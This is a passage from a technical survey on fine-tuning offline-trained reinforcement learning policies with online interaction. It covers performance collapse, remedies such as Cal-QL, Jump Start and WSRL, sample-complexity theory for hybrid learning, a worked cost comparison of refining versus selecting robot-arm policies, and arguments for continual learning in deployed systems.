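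If fine-tuning stops using the offline data, the policy's performance can fall permanently. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unlearning, an early drop from which the policy may recover, from forgetting, after which recovery is nearly impossible. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and another offline method fell to almost zero and stayed there. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a "downward spiral" in the critic. New runs reach actions that pessimistic training gave very low values, those values enter the targets for earlier steps, and the underestimates spread. If the pessimistic penalty stays on, it also keeps pushing down the values of untried actions.

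Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, put more weight on the opposite error. In their example, the network happens to overvalue a state that never appears in the log, so offline training does not correct the value. One exploratory action then takes the agent to that state, the inflated value raises the action's estimated value, and the policy starts to prefer the action. They also found that, in the first 10,000 steps of fine-tuning with SAC, an offline-trained policy moved towards actions that the original critic had rated highly but the original policy had avoided. This suggests that the log contained little evidence for those actions.

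These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different offline algorithms. CQL lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Wang and colleagues mostly used InAC, which excludes actions missing from the log when it trains the policy and so never corrects their values. They also trained several critics and used the lowest estimate as the target. With ten critics, performance on two of three simulated robots dropped quickly and had not recovered after 700,000 steps. With two critics, performance still dropped severely at first, but the policies learned faster and ended up better. Fine-tuning worked best when the estimates were closest to the real returns, so making them more pessimistic does not always help.

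A better starting policy has more performance to lose. On one of the three robots, policies trained on better logs suffered larger drops, and on the other two every policy fell to a nearly random level before recovering. Wang and colleagues also blended a near-optimal starting policy with the good policy that SAC eventually reached. A blend of 70 per cent old and 30 per cent new performed almost as badly as a random policy, and performance approached the optimum only when the new policy made up more than about 80 per cent. This shows that small, steady steps can still lead to a drop, although the blends follow only a straight line between the two policies and other routes might avoid bad policies.

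### Pessimism against exploration

Pessimism keeps a policy from finding better actions, but switching it off when fine-tuning starts is risky. Mark, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fine-Tuning Offline Policies with Optimistic Action Selection* that a sudden change of objective can destroy what the policy learned offline.

Wang and colleagues found that three offline algorithms largely avoided the drop in performance when they continued their own updates during fine-tuning. SAC, started from an offline-trained policy, dropped sharply but clearly outperformed them in a couple of environments. The remedies below are all meant to achieve SAC's improvement without the drop.

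### Changing the update rule

One way to limit the damage is to let the policy imitate only actions that someone has actually taken, with more weight on the good ones. *AWAC* (2020) introduced this for fine-tuning, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, developed it further. The policy update is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in B}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\tau}\right)\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

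where V(s) is the value of the state and Q − V, the advantage, is how much better the action is than that baseline. The action a comes from the buffer, so the policy update never asks for the value of an invented action. IQL protects the critic in the same way. Lei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-O4*, write out its two losses:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\lambda-\mathbf 1(u<0)|\,u^2\right],\quad u=\hat Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

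$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\left[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\right]$$

The indicator **1**(u < 0) is 1 when the action is worse than V(s) and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0.9, an action above V counts nine times as much as one below it. Suppose half the logged carries are slow, with a value of 0.60, and half are at medium speed, with a value of 0.70. The ordinary average is 0.65, but this loss gives V = 0.69, which is close to the value of the best logged action and requires no search over unlogged ones. With τ at 0.1, the medium-speed carry gets a weight of e^0.1 (1.11) and the slow one e^−0.9 (0.41). A policy that fits these weights picks medium speed 73 per cent of the time instead of 50.

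The same restriction limits how fast the policy improves. A good new action can gain weight only after the policy happens to try it and it enters the buffer. Wang and colleagues found several algorithms, including AWAC and IQL, stable but slow, with IQL the less stable of the two. Khan and colleagues keep the exponential weights but apply them to a short list of actions that includes some drawn uniformly at random, so the update can favour an action missing from the log. On all five simplified Atari games they tried, their pre-trained policies beat versions trained only online.

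Nakamoto and colleagues correct the critic's scale instead. They call a critic calibrated if its estimate for the learned policy is, in every logged state, at least the true value of some reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. That value is easy to estimate from the returns in the log. Their method, Cal-QL, changes one term of CQL's penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\in D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\max\bigl(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\bigr)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

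D is the log and V^μ(s) is the reference value. When an estimate falls below the reference, the maximum no longer depends on it and the penalty stops lowering it. If the operators succeed 65 per cent of the time once the arm holds the part, a calibrated estimate for the policy is at least 0.65, so the toss, at 0.40, can't overtake it. An action with a true value of 0.68 still could, but switching to it would lower the arm's success rate by only two percentage points.

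Cal-QL beat the best earlier methods on nine of 11 benchmark tasks. Correcting the scale removed much of the drop, which supports the explanation as well as the method. But a neural network can't guarantee calibration in every state. Zhou and colleagues found that Cal-QL's performance still dropped when they removed the log during fine-tuning, and that it then had trouble improving on its starting policy.

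Uni-O4 keeps the same objective offline and online by using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for both. PPO learns from fresh data and limits each policy update with a clipping rule. Once an action has become much more or less likely than before the update, the rule removes the incentive to push its probability further. Lei and colleagues report that Uni-O4 improved steadily on simulated robots where the performance of SAC and an ensemble method dropped at first.

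### Leaving part of the control with the old policy

Policy expansion, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, freezes a copy of the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the program picks between the two at random, with probabilities that rise with the critic's estimates. This keeps the old policy from being overwritten, but the program can still favour the worse action if the critic rates it higher. If the old policy proposes the carry in the middle row of the table and the new one proposes the toss, then with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/0.1) the program picks the toss 73 per cent of the time. The success rate is then 48 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for always carrying and 40 per cent for always tossing.

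Starting from near-optimal policies, Wang and colleagues tested policy expansion, a method that penalises KL divergence from a recent copy of the policy, and a method that pre-trains an ensemble with CQL. Each method's performance dropped on at least one of two simulated robots.

Jump Start, from Uchendu and colleagues (2023), has the old policy control the first h steps of each run and the learning policy control the rest. At first the learning policy controls only the end of the run, where a mistake has little time to do damage. An earlier mistake can put the arm in unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps. As long as performance doesn't drop, h shrinks and the learning policy controls more of the run.

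The difficulty is deciding when to shrink h. Jump Start does so when the latest performance is better than 1 − ε times the previous best. Wang and colleagues found that near-optimal starting policies needed a small tolerance ε and weaker ones a large one, so an engineer would have to run the whole procedure several times to find the right value. Fixed schedules did no better. Wang and colleagues tried three shapes at several speeds, and every one led to a severe drop in performance.

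Their replacement, Automatic Jump Start, uses fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) to estimate the value of a combined policy that follows the old policy for h steps and then the learner. After each run, if this estimate is at least as high as the initial estimate for the old policy, h shrinks by 2T/j, where T is the length of a run and j is the planned number of runs. With 500 runs of 1,000 steps, each successful check gives the learner four more steps, so it could control whole runs after 250 successful checks. The old policy also keeps learning, using the cautious InAC rule.

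Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots with three logs each, of near-optimal, mixed and medium quality. They ran each of the nine combinations with 15 random seeds and did no tuning. They measured the drop as

$$\frac{G_{\text{worst}}-G_0}{G_0}$$

where G₀ is the return of the offline policy and G_worst the worst return during fine-tuning. For improvement, they replaced G_worst with the average return over the last tenth of fine-tuning. On average, Automatic Jump Start improved about as much as SAC with a much smaller drop. Compared with InAC alone, it dropped slightly more and improved more. It also ended well above the Jump Start variants, including one whose tolerance they had tuned over 0, 5 and 10 per cent.

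The drop measure is harsh, because even a policy that never changes has a worst run. If a run of the arm scores 0 or 1, a single failure counts as a 100 per cent drop, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the size of any one drop. The method also relies on FQE, which misranked policies badly in the Atari experiments. The three robots all walk or run and receive frequent rewards. With a near-optimal policy for one of them, the learner ended up controlling fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps, so the method avoided the drop partly by giving the learner very little control.

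### Exploring on purpose

Mark and colleagues keep the training objective and change only how the robot chooses actions while it collects data. It favours actions with higher estimated values than those the pessimistic policy would choose by itself. They report 56 per cent more return on average than the alternatives on several movement, navigation and manipulation tasks.

McInroe, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, examine a rule that adds uncertainty explicitly:

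$$a_t=\arg\max_a\ \bigl[Q_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a)+\lambda\,Q_{\text{std}}(s_t,a)\bigr]$$

An ensemble of critics provides the mean and standard deviation. Adding λ standard deviations to the mean gives an upper confidence bound, as before, but for single actions instead of whole policies. If the estimates are 0.70 ± 0.02 for the carry and 0.60 ± 0.10 for an untried arc, then with λ = 2 the bounds are 0.74 and 0.80, so the arm tries the arc.

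However, the result depends on which networks are used to estimate uncertainty. McInroe and colleagues ranked unfamiliar transitions once by disagreement among critics and once by disagreement among models of the environment. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.55 on one simulated robot and −0.57 on another. An engineer limited to a few thousand steps could therefore have the robot explore quite different transitions by choosing a different ensemble, with no clear reason to prefer either.

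Another approach adds a bonus to the reward for visiting unfamiliar states. McInroe and colleagues tried five bonus sizes over 50,000 steps. Large bonuses made returns drop sharply at the start of fine-tuning, because the critic had learned from the original reward and now had to fit a different one. Their own method leaves the reward unchanged and plans several steps ahead to reach situations that are rare in the log but close to what the current policy does. On a simple walking task, it often found the optimal policy in as few as 10,000 steps, even when the log came from random actions.

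*Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023) separates collecting data from producing the final policy. An exploration policy uses the whole interaction budget and may seek exploration bonuses. A pessimistic offline algorithm then trains a new policy on both the old and new data, using only the real reward. Retraining takes more computation but no more trials. Because the final policy isn't trained on the bonus, a poor exploration policy does no lasting harm in a test cell.

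### Whether to keep the log

Many fine-tuning methods draw part of each batch, often half, from the original log. Zhou and colleagues tested why this helps by setting the logged share at 0, 5, 10 or 25 per cent. With less logged data, the critic's estimates for logged states drifted further off. Its errors on new data stayed small throughout, so checking only the new data would not have revealed the drift.

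But keeping the log also slows later improvement. On three tasks, fine-tuning a Cal-QL policy with the log was slower than RLPD, which starts from a random network and draws half of each batch from the log. This suggests that offline training had contributed little.

Zhou and colleagues' alternative, WSRL, discards the log. The offline policy first runs unchanged for 5,000 steps to fill the buffer. SAC then trains it without pessimism, using ten critics and four updates per step. WSRL usually learned faster and reached a higher return than methods that kept the log. Without the warm-up, it did worse or varied far more between runs. Filling the buffer with the same number of logged transitions helped less, probably because warm-up data comes from states that the policy will visit. The policy doesn't change during the warm-up, so those runs also measure its value.

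Other tasks gave the opposite result. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, show WSRL far ahead of RLPD on a maze task and far behind on a task in which a simulated hand moves an object. They propose that fine-tuning should stay close to whichever is better, the starting policy or the behaviour in the log. Their analysis starts from an identity:

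$$\max_n J(\pi_n)=J^*_{\text{off}}+\Bigl(\min_n J(\pi_n)-J^*_{\text{off}}\Bigr)+\Bigl(\max_n J(\pi_n)-\min_n J(\pi_n)\Bigr)$$

J\*_off is the better of the two starting values, and n is the number of policies along the lineage. Suppose the arm's policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the operators succeed 65 per cent of the time. If the policy's success rate falls to 40 per cent before reaching 85, the terms are 70 − 30 + 45 = 85. The identity holds for any numbers, so only experiments can support the proposal.

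Li and colleagues combined 21 tasks and logs with three offline algorithms and ran each of the 63 settings with ten seeds. In each setting they compared the best method that relied on the starting policy with the best one that relied on the log:

| Starting point | Settings | Policy-based method won | No clear difference | Log-based method won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than log | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
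| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Log better than policy | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The proposal correctly predicted 45 of the 63 outcomes (71 per cent) and got the direction wrong in only three. Always predicting a win for the policy-based method would have been right in 27. When the log was better than the policy, keeping the log but resetting the network to random weights beat keeping both the log and the trained network in 13 of 23 settings, so in those settings the offline training hurt performance. When the policy was better, a warm-up beat continued pessimism in 27 of 32 settings, and continued pessimism won only where the policy was already close to optimal.

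The critic's errors are consistent with this account. In a representative pair of tasks, fine-tuning without the logged data raised the critic's error on that data above 1,000 when the policy was worse than the log, and its value estimates diverged. The error peaked near 100 when the policy was better than the log, and the estimates did not diverge.

To apply the rule, engineers need the value of both starting points. They can calculate the log's average return from existing data, but measuring the policy's value takes new trials, which could be run in a warm-up phase. The rule also does not account for coverage, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. A log with a low average return may still contain the only examples of a crucial grip.

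Storage costs, privacy rules or licences sometimes prevent engineers from keeping the log. *ANCHOR* (2026) addresses this case with a temporary KL penalty that holds the policy near its offline version during early fine-tuning, while CQL's penalty drops at once to a small constant. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found a fault in the policy that is separate from the critic's errors. Many recent methods include a model that imitates the logged actions. If this model keeps training after the log is gone, it imitates the agent's own recent behaviour instead. That behaviour is narrow at first, so the range of actions available to the agent shrinks.

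Their remedy is to freeze the imitation model and keep training the critic. In the simplest version, the frozen model proposes several actions and the robot takes the one with the highest estimate. This is best-of-n sampling with a scorer that keeps learning. They tested three algorithms on 35 simulated tasks, with three seeds per task and a million online steps. The earlier they stopped the imitation training, the better the final success rate tended to be:

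| Imitation stops after | Moving two cubes | Ant playing football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Making the imitation term ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse. A warm-up of 25,000 transitions did, but freezing the model gave better results. With the frozen model, the policy could also improve when the original log was poor, perhaps because a broad range of mostly clumsy actions includes some good ones.

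Freezing failed with a simple Gaussian policy, which centres its actions on a single choice in each state. Islam and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning without the log may need a model that can represent several distinct good actions. Such a model can't always be necessary, because Zhou and colleagues successfully fine-tuned WSRL's SAC policy, which is normally Gaussian too. Their warm-up and ten critics, or their different tasks, could explain the difference. The frozen models often performed nearly as well as methods that kept the log, so engineers who are allowed to keep a good log have little reason to discard it.

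### Real robots and vision-language-action models

Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real arm, a seven-jointed Franka Panda that had to fit a block with pegs into matching holes. It worked from two wrist cameras and its own joint readings. The log held about 17,000 transitions of mixed quality, saved from an earlier online training run. They evaluated each policy from 20 starting positions:

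| Policy | Online training time | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Offline policy (Cal-QL) | None | 13 of 20 |
| WSRL | 18 minutes | 20 of 20 |
| SERL, trained from scratch with the log | 50 minutes | 0 of 20 |

The warm-up took 11 of the 18 minutes. SERL, a robot-learning system built on RLPD, often drifted into unfamiliar positions and stopped, or hovered over the holes without inserting the block. The improvement from 13 to 20 successes in 20 trials is unlikely to be luck. If the two policies were equally good, all seven failures would fall on the offline one less than 1 per cent of the time. But a policy with a true success rate of 86 per cent would pass 20 trials in a row about one time in 20, so the fine-tuned policy may still fail sometimes. The test also covered only one task, and the log came from that same task.

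Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions, usually learn by imitating large, varied collections of demonstrations. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) studies online reinforcement learning on top of such a policy, without an offline reinforcement learning stage. Skipping that stage leaves no pessimistic critic to recalibrate, but online training then starts with an untrained critic, which can harm the policy just as much.

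Evidence from smaller policies is mixed on whether this matters. When Zhou and colleagues removed the pre-trained critic from WSRL, learning slowed on maze tasks, where the log covered a wide range of situations, but hardly changed in some other domains. Removing the pre-trained policy hurt much more on the kitchen tasks. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a new critic for the online phase and reports that a critic starting from scratch often disrupts the policy. It therefore trains the new critic on the log and some fresh samples before the policy begins to change. For a vision-language-action model, engineers could warm up the critic in the same way, or use an older technique, residual policy learning, which leaves the large model fixed and trains a small policy to correct its actions.

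## The argument for refining instead of choosing

The argument for spending the arm's 160 trials on refinement has four premises:

1. Selection can never produce a better policy than the best candidate.
2. Fine-tuning can reach better policies from the candidates in the pool.
3. The budget is large enough to reach them.
4. The reward that fine-tuning maximises is the one that matters to the factory.

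If selection means installing one candidate unchanged, then by definition it can do no better than the best candidate in the pool. A program that combines specialists can do better than any one of them. Suppose one candidate places 90 per cent of small parts and 50 per cent of large ones, and another does the reverse. With equal numbers of each size, each candidate places 70 per cent overall, but a program that assigns each part to the better candidate for its size places 90 per cent. As with best-of-n sampling, this program can be added to the pool as another candidate, and the limit then applies to the larger pool. Selection often falls short of the limit because ranking candidates from logs is hard and trials are noisy.

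Both approaches need a sound reward, but a faulty one can do more damage under refinement, which can find behaviour that nobody has seen. Selection can only switch among 16 behaviours that engineers can watch in advance. If the reward is sound, the argument for refinement depends on whether it can reach better policies and how much effort that takes.

### Two kinds of regret

Let J_pool be the value of the best candidate, and J_reach(B) the value of the best policy that fine-tuning could produce from any candidate with a budget of B, counting the candidates themselves. If the engineers install a policy π̂, then

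$$J_{\text{reach}}(B)-J(\hat\pi)=\bigl[J_{\text{reach}}(B)-J_{\text{pool}}\bigr]+\bigl[J_{\text{pool}}-J(\hat\pi)\bigr]$$

The left side is the regret against the best reachable policy, and the last bracket is the regret against the best candidate. The difference between them is the headroom, the amount by which fine-tuning could improve on the best candidate. In the earlier example, with the best candidate at 70 per cent and the best lineage at 85 per cent, the headroom is 15 points. A refined policy at 80 per cent has a regret of −10 points against the best candidate and 5 points against the best reachable policy.

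Headroom is never negative, because the engineers could always have left the best candidate alone. Refinement can still hurt, because J_reach(B) is the best outcome in hindsight, with the right starting candidate and stopping point. J_reach(B) also depends on the fine-tuning algorithm and even the random seed. Theorists therefore usually measure regret against the optimal policy π*, which depends only on the task, and ask how many episodes an algorithm needs to come within ε of it.

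### When the starting policy covers the best one

Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, give the learner a reference policy μ, which it can run or ignore in each episode. The task has S states, A actions and H steps. They measure the quality of μ by its single-policy concentrability coefficient:

$$C^{*}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

Here d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Suppose the best policy starts a medium-speed carry from a certain position in 60 per cent of runs, and the reference policy μ does so in 15 per cent. The ratio is 4, and C* is the largest such ratio over all states, actions and steps. If the best policy ever does something that μ never does, C* is infinite.

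There are two simple strategies. The learner can run μ in every episode and train a pessimistic offline algorithm on the results, which takes on the order of H³SC*/ε² episodes when ε is small. Or it can ignore μ and explore from scratch, which takes on the order of H³SA/ε². One would expect a mixture of the two to do better. But Xie and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least on the order of

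$$\frac{H^3 S\,\min\{C^*,A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. With ten actions and C* = 4, running μ and training offline is already as good as any method can be, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With C* = 50, exploring from scratch is.

The tasks used to prove the bound consist of many separate choices, about one for each state and step. In each, one action is slightly better than the rest, and it is always among the first K, where K is the smaller of C* and A. The reference policy μ picks each of those K actions equally often. This rules out the other actions but doesn't show which of the K is best, so the learner still has to try all K many times, which running μ already does.

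A finite C* is a demanding condition for an offline-trained candidate. If a candidate always takes the same action in a given state, C* is finite only if the candidate already acts optimally in every state the best policy visits, in which case it needs no refinement. A mixed group of human operators is more likely to meet the condition, because at each step at least one of them may take the right action.

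Xie and colleagues suspected that this condition was what left a mixture with nothing to gain, and they weakened it. In their second setting, μ covers the best policy only up to step h\*, with a ratio of at most C. Their algorithm, HOOVI, first runs μ up to that step and explores optimistically from there to the end. It then collects more data with μ and trains the early steps offline. The number of episodes is on the order of

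$$\frac{H^2h_*SC+(H-h_*)^3SAC^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With 100 steps, ten actions and C = 2, the numerator is 1.84 million times S if μ is good for the first 90 steps, compared with 10 million times S for exploring from scratch. If μ is good for only the first 30, the numerator rises to 14.3 million times S, and the mixture no longer has the better bound. These ratios are rough because the formulas leave out constants, but they fit the intuition that refinement helps most when a policy is nearly right and fails in one limited stretch. For the arm, that might be a candidate that grips and carries an object well but releases it badly.

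### When the log has gaps

In that work, every episode the learner runs counts toward its total, including those that run μ. A factory that already has a log needs to count only new episodes. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022) call this setting FineTuneRL in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*.

They define a coefficient that combines the log with the best use of T new episodes. Their version covers tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. When every state-action pair has its own feature, the coefficient for step h is

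$$\min_{\text{exp}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{N_h(s,a)+T\,d_h^{\text{exp}}(s,a)}}{\max\{(J^*-J(\pi))^2,\ \varepsilon^2\}}$$

N_h(s, a) is the number of log entries for a pair, "exp" is the exploration plan and J\* is the optimal value. The numerator is large for a policy that relies on pairs with little data. The denominator means less data is needed on bad policies, since a rough estimate is enough to reject them.

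The learner needs enough new episodes to bring the coefficient below 1/β, where β depends on the size of the task and the confidence required. If the arm only had to choose its carrying speed, the number of tries needed at each speed would be β divided by the square of that speed's shortfall from the best, or by ε² if that is larger. A speed 30 points worse than the best would need about 11β tries, and one 2 points worse would need 2,500β when ε is 2 points. Logged tries count towards these totals. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that the resulting number of new episodes is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, apart from factors of H and some smaller terms.

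They also construct a task in which the log and new trials together beat either alone. From the start, the learner moves to one of two states, each with three actions. In one state the actions are so similar that telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tries, but the log already contains enough. In the other, a few tries of each action would reveal the best one, but the log covers only one of the three. For ε = 0.01, leaving out constants:

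| Data used | Result |
|---|---|
| Log only | Shortfall of about 0.1, ten times the tolerance |
| New episodes only | About 10,000 episodes needed |
| Both | About 1,600 episodes needed |

Most of the 1,600 episodes go toward learning how to reach the places worth exploring, and Wagenmaker and Pacchiano don't know whether those episodes are avoidable in general. Their algorithm is also impractical for all but the smallest tasks, because it has to go through a list of policies that grows exponentially with the number of features and steps.

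The negative result and the positive ones differ mainly in whether the reference policy covers everything the best policy does. With full coverage, more data from the reference policy will eventually identify the best policy, so exploration has no special advantage. A few well-chosen trials might fill a gap in coverage that no amount of reference data can. Leaving the logged data out of the sample count also matters, because old data then reduces the number of new samples needed instead of adding to the total.

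Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, give a formula that makes this easier to see. With N₀ logged and N₁ new episodes, the final policy's shortfall is on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0/C+N_1}}$$

and no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. Their C measures how much harder it is to estimate the best policy's value from the log than the behaviour policy's. Dividing N₀ by C therefore converts logged episodes into an equivalent number of trials. For the arm's 160 trials and a log of 10,000 runs:

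| C | Trials the log is worth | Shortfall compared with log alone | Shortfall compared with trials alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The trials add little when the log is good and provide nearly all the useful data when it is very bad. Combining the two sources gives at most twice as much useful data as the better one, so it cuts the shortfall by at most 29 per cent compared with using that source alone. This agrees with the negative result of Xie and colleagues, which also limited a mixture's gain to a constant factor.

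A single number can't describe a log that covers most of the task well and the rest not at all. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines C\*(σ), which is C\* with the worst-covered portion of the task left out, provided the best policy spends at most a share σ of its steps there. Suppose the best policy spends 5 per cent of its steps releasing the part at an angle that the log never shows. Then C\* is infinite, but C\*(0.05) may be only 2. The paper's algorithm explores the missing portion, imitates the log elsewhere and trains a pessimistic policy on all the data. The amount of online exploration it needs may be only proportional to σ, and it can outperform offline training even when both use the same total number of episodes, including those in the log.

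Simpler methods also have guarantees. Tan and Xu (2024), in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage*, load the log into the replay buffer of a standard optimistic algorithm and prove a benefit even when the log doesn't cover the best policy. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, avoid optimistic exploration, which can be computationally intractable, by fitting a Q function to the logged and new data together. Their guarantee weakens as the log's coverage gets worse, and Wagenmaker and Pacchiano point out that it can become weaker than the guarantee for ignoring the log.

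These theorems and Zanette's tasks, which are nearly hopeless from fixed data but easy for a learner that can adapt its queries, support the premise that better policies are reachable. The theorems offer less support for the premise about the budget, because most of their algorithms plan their exploration or act optimistically, and practical fine-tuning of neural networks often does neither. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds to the evidence of slow improvement and collapsing policies.

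### Improvement without optimality

The worst-case bound of Xie and colleagues is also very large. For 10 steps, 100 states, C* = 4 and ε = 0.05, it is 160 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. Yet Zhou and colleagues needed only 18 minutes to improve a real robot arm. Real tasks are more regular than worst cases, and the arm only had to improve, whereas the bound is for getting provably close to the optimum.

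Huang, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Non-adaptive Online Finetuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study the more modest goal of improving on a reference policy as much as possible. Their learner has a fixed number of trials and must choose one data-collection policy in advance, as a hospital might when every change needs approval.

The guaranteed improvement is often close to zero, whichever data-collection policy the learner chooses, because the logged data usually can't rule out that the reference policy is already the best one. Pessimistic training makes this likely, since it picks the policy that would be best if every option were as bad as the data plausibly allow. Huang and colleagues therefore plan the trials only for cases where an improvement of at least Δ is possible. In a simulation with three options, where the best policy was 0.3 better than the reference policy,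 their method gained almost all of that improvement for any Δ between 0.1 and 0.4.

They combine this with a safeguard that, with high probability, keeps the final policy from being worse than the reference. With a few options that have fixed success rates, the learner switches only if the new option's lower confidence bound is above the old one's upper bound. Suppose the factory runs the old policy and a refined one 80 times each. With their formula and a failure probability of 5 per cent, each bound lies 16.5 points from the observed rate, so the refined policy's observed success rate must be 33 points higher for the learner to switch. A policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would usually not replace one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Sharper bounds would reduce the required gap, but the check would still leave little of a 160-trial budget for refinement.

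Trials can also show only that no improvement was available. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano describe a task in which one action always succeeds, the others do slightly worse, and the log contains only the best action. A pessimistic algorithm correctly sticks with that action. But to guarantee that its choice is within ε of the best, the learner must try every other action on the order of 1/ε² times. For ε = 0.05, that is about 400 tries of each action, and they leave the policy unchanged.

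### A break-even case

Suppose the best candidate scores 70 and refinement starts from another that scores 60. The refined policy's score drops to 40, stays there for ten iterations, then rises by 4 points per iteration until it reaches 90. It passes 70 at iteration 18 and reaches 90 at iteration 23. The table compares the two approaches at different budgets, counting each point scored in each iteration as one unit of reward. "Best checkpoint" means the highest-scoring policy so far in the lineage, including the starting candidate.

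| Iterations | Best candidate | Latest refined policy | Best checkpoint | Total reward, best candidate | Total reward, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 40 | 60 | 560 | 320 |
| 18 | 70 | 72 | 72 | 1,260 | 864 |
| 30 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 2,100 | 1,912 |
| 40 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 2,800 | 2,812 |
| 60 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 4,200 | 4,612 |

If only the final policy matters, selection scores 30 points higher with a budget of 8, and refinement scores 20 points higher with a budget of 40. The break-even point depends heavily on the rate of improvement. At 1 point per iteration instead of 4, the refined policy would pass 70 only at iteration 41, and a budget of 40 would favour selection. The engineers don't know this rate in advance, and after ten iterations at a score of 40, they can't easily tell whether the drop is temporary or permanent.

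Keeping the best checkpoint limits the damage but doesn't make refining break even any sooner. With a budget of 8, the engineers fall back on the starting candidate and lose 10 points instead of 30. To lose none, they would also have to keep the pool's best candidate as a fallback and know that it is the best. Scoring checkpoints also uses up trials. If scoring each one takes as much interaction as producing it, as in the procedure of Bozkurt and colleagues, a budget of 40 allows only 20 iterations. The refined policy then scores 80, which still beats selection. But a budget of 30 allows only 15 iterations, and selection wins.

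Selection stays ahead on total reward for much longer, because the refined policy has to make up for its early losses. The refined policy is 398 points behind after iteration 17 and takes the lead only at iteration 40, when it is 12 points ahead. If the engineers refine the policy in a test cell while the line runs the best policy available, the line earns 70 per iteration until iteration 18 and a total of 3,210 by iteration 40. This avoids the loss in production, but the factory has to pay for a second arm.

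A log that helps the final policy may not help much with total reward. For regret summed over the new episodes, Huang, Li and colleagues derive a rate of

$$\frac{N_1}{\sqrt{N_0/C^{-}+N_1}}$$

where C⁻ measures how well the log covers the suboptimal policies instead of the best one. Logged failures of the fast swing would teach the arm little about the best way to carry a part, but they would save it from trying the swing on the line. An archive of mistakes may therefore be more useful for learning in production than for learning in a test cell.

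### When the environment changes

So far, both the theory and the break-even case have assumed a fixed environment. On a production line, gripper pads wear down and suppliers change the parts. The values of the candidates then change, so the best one in January may not be the best in June, and the log also gets out of date.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They criticise the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", in which engineers train a policy, freeze it and retrain it when its performance has fallen too far. This worked for well-known systems that played backgammon and Go or steered balloons in the stratosphere, they argue, because the environments were stable or easy to simulate, or because the deployments were short or local.

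The argument applies to what its proponents call measurable deployment, in which a system lacks the capacity, time or computing power to find an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal in use. A coding assistant, for example, can record which suggestions programmers accept. If an optimal policy is within reach, as it is for checkers, which a program has solved, learning can stop. Otherwise, every fixed policy will handle some situations less well than it could, and a system that stops learning discards the information in the reward signal about how to do better.

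Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why the situations keep changing. The system's own actions alter its environment, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Outside conditions change with the seasons, the market or the age of the hardware. People revise the goals, for instance after a new regulation. And some situations are new because no finite period of training can include everything.

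Their main commercial examples are Lyft and Cursor Tab. Each time Lyft's software assigns a driver to a passenger, it moves a car, which changes the matches possible next. In 2021 the company introduced a matching system that updates its value estimates from live results. Behdin and colleagues cite more than $30 million in extra annual revenue, along with shorter pickup times. Lyft first alternated between policies in production to measure their effects, and its team admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on users' responses and release a new model every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

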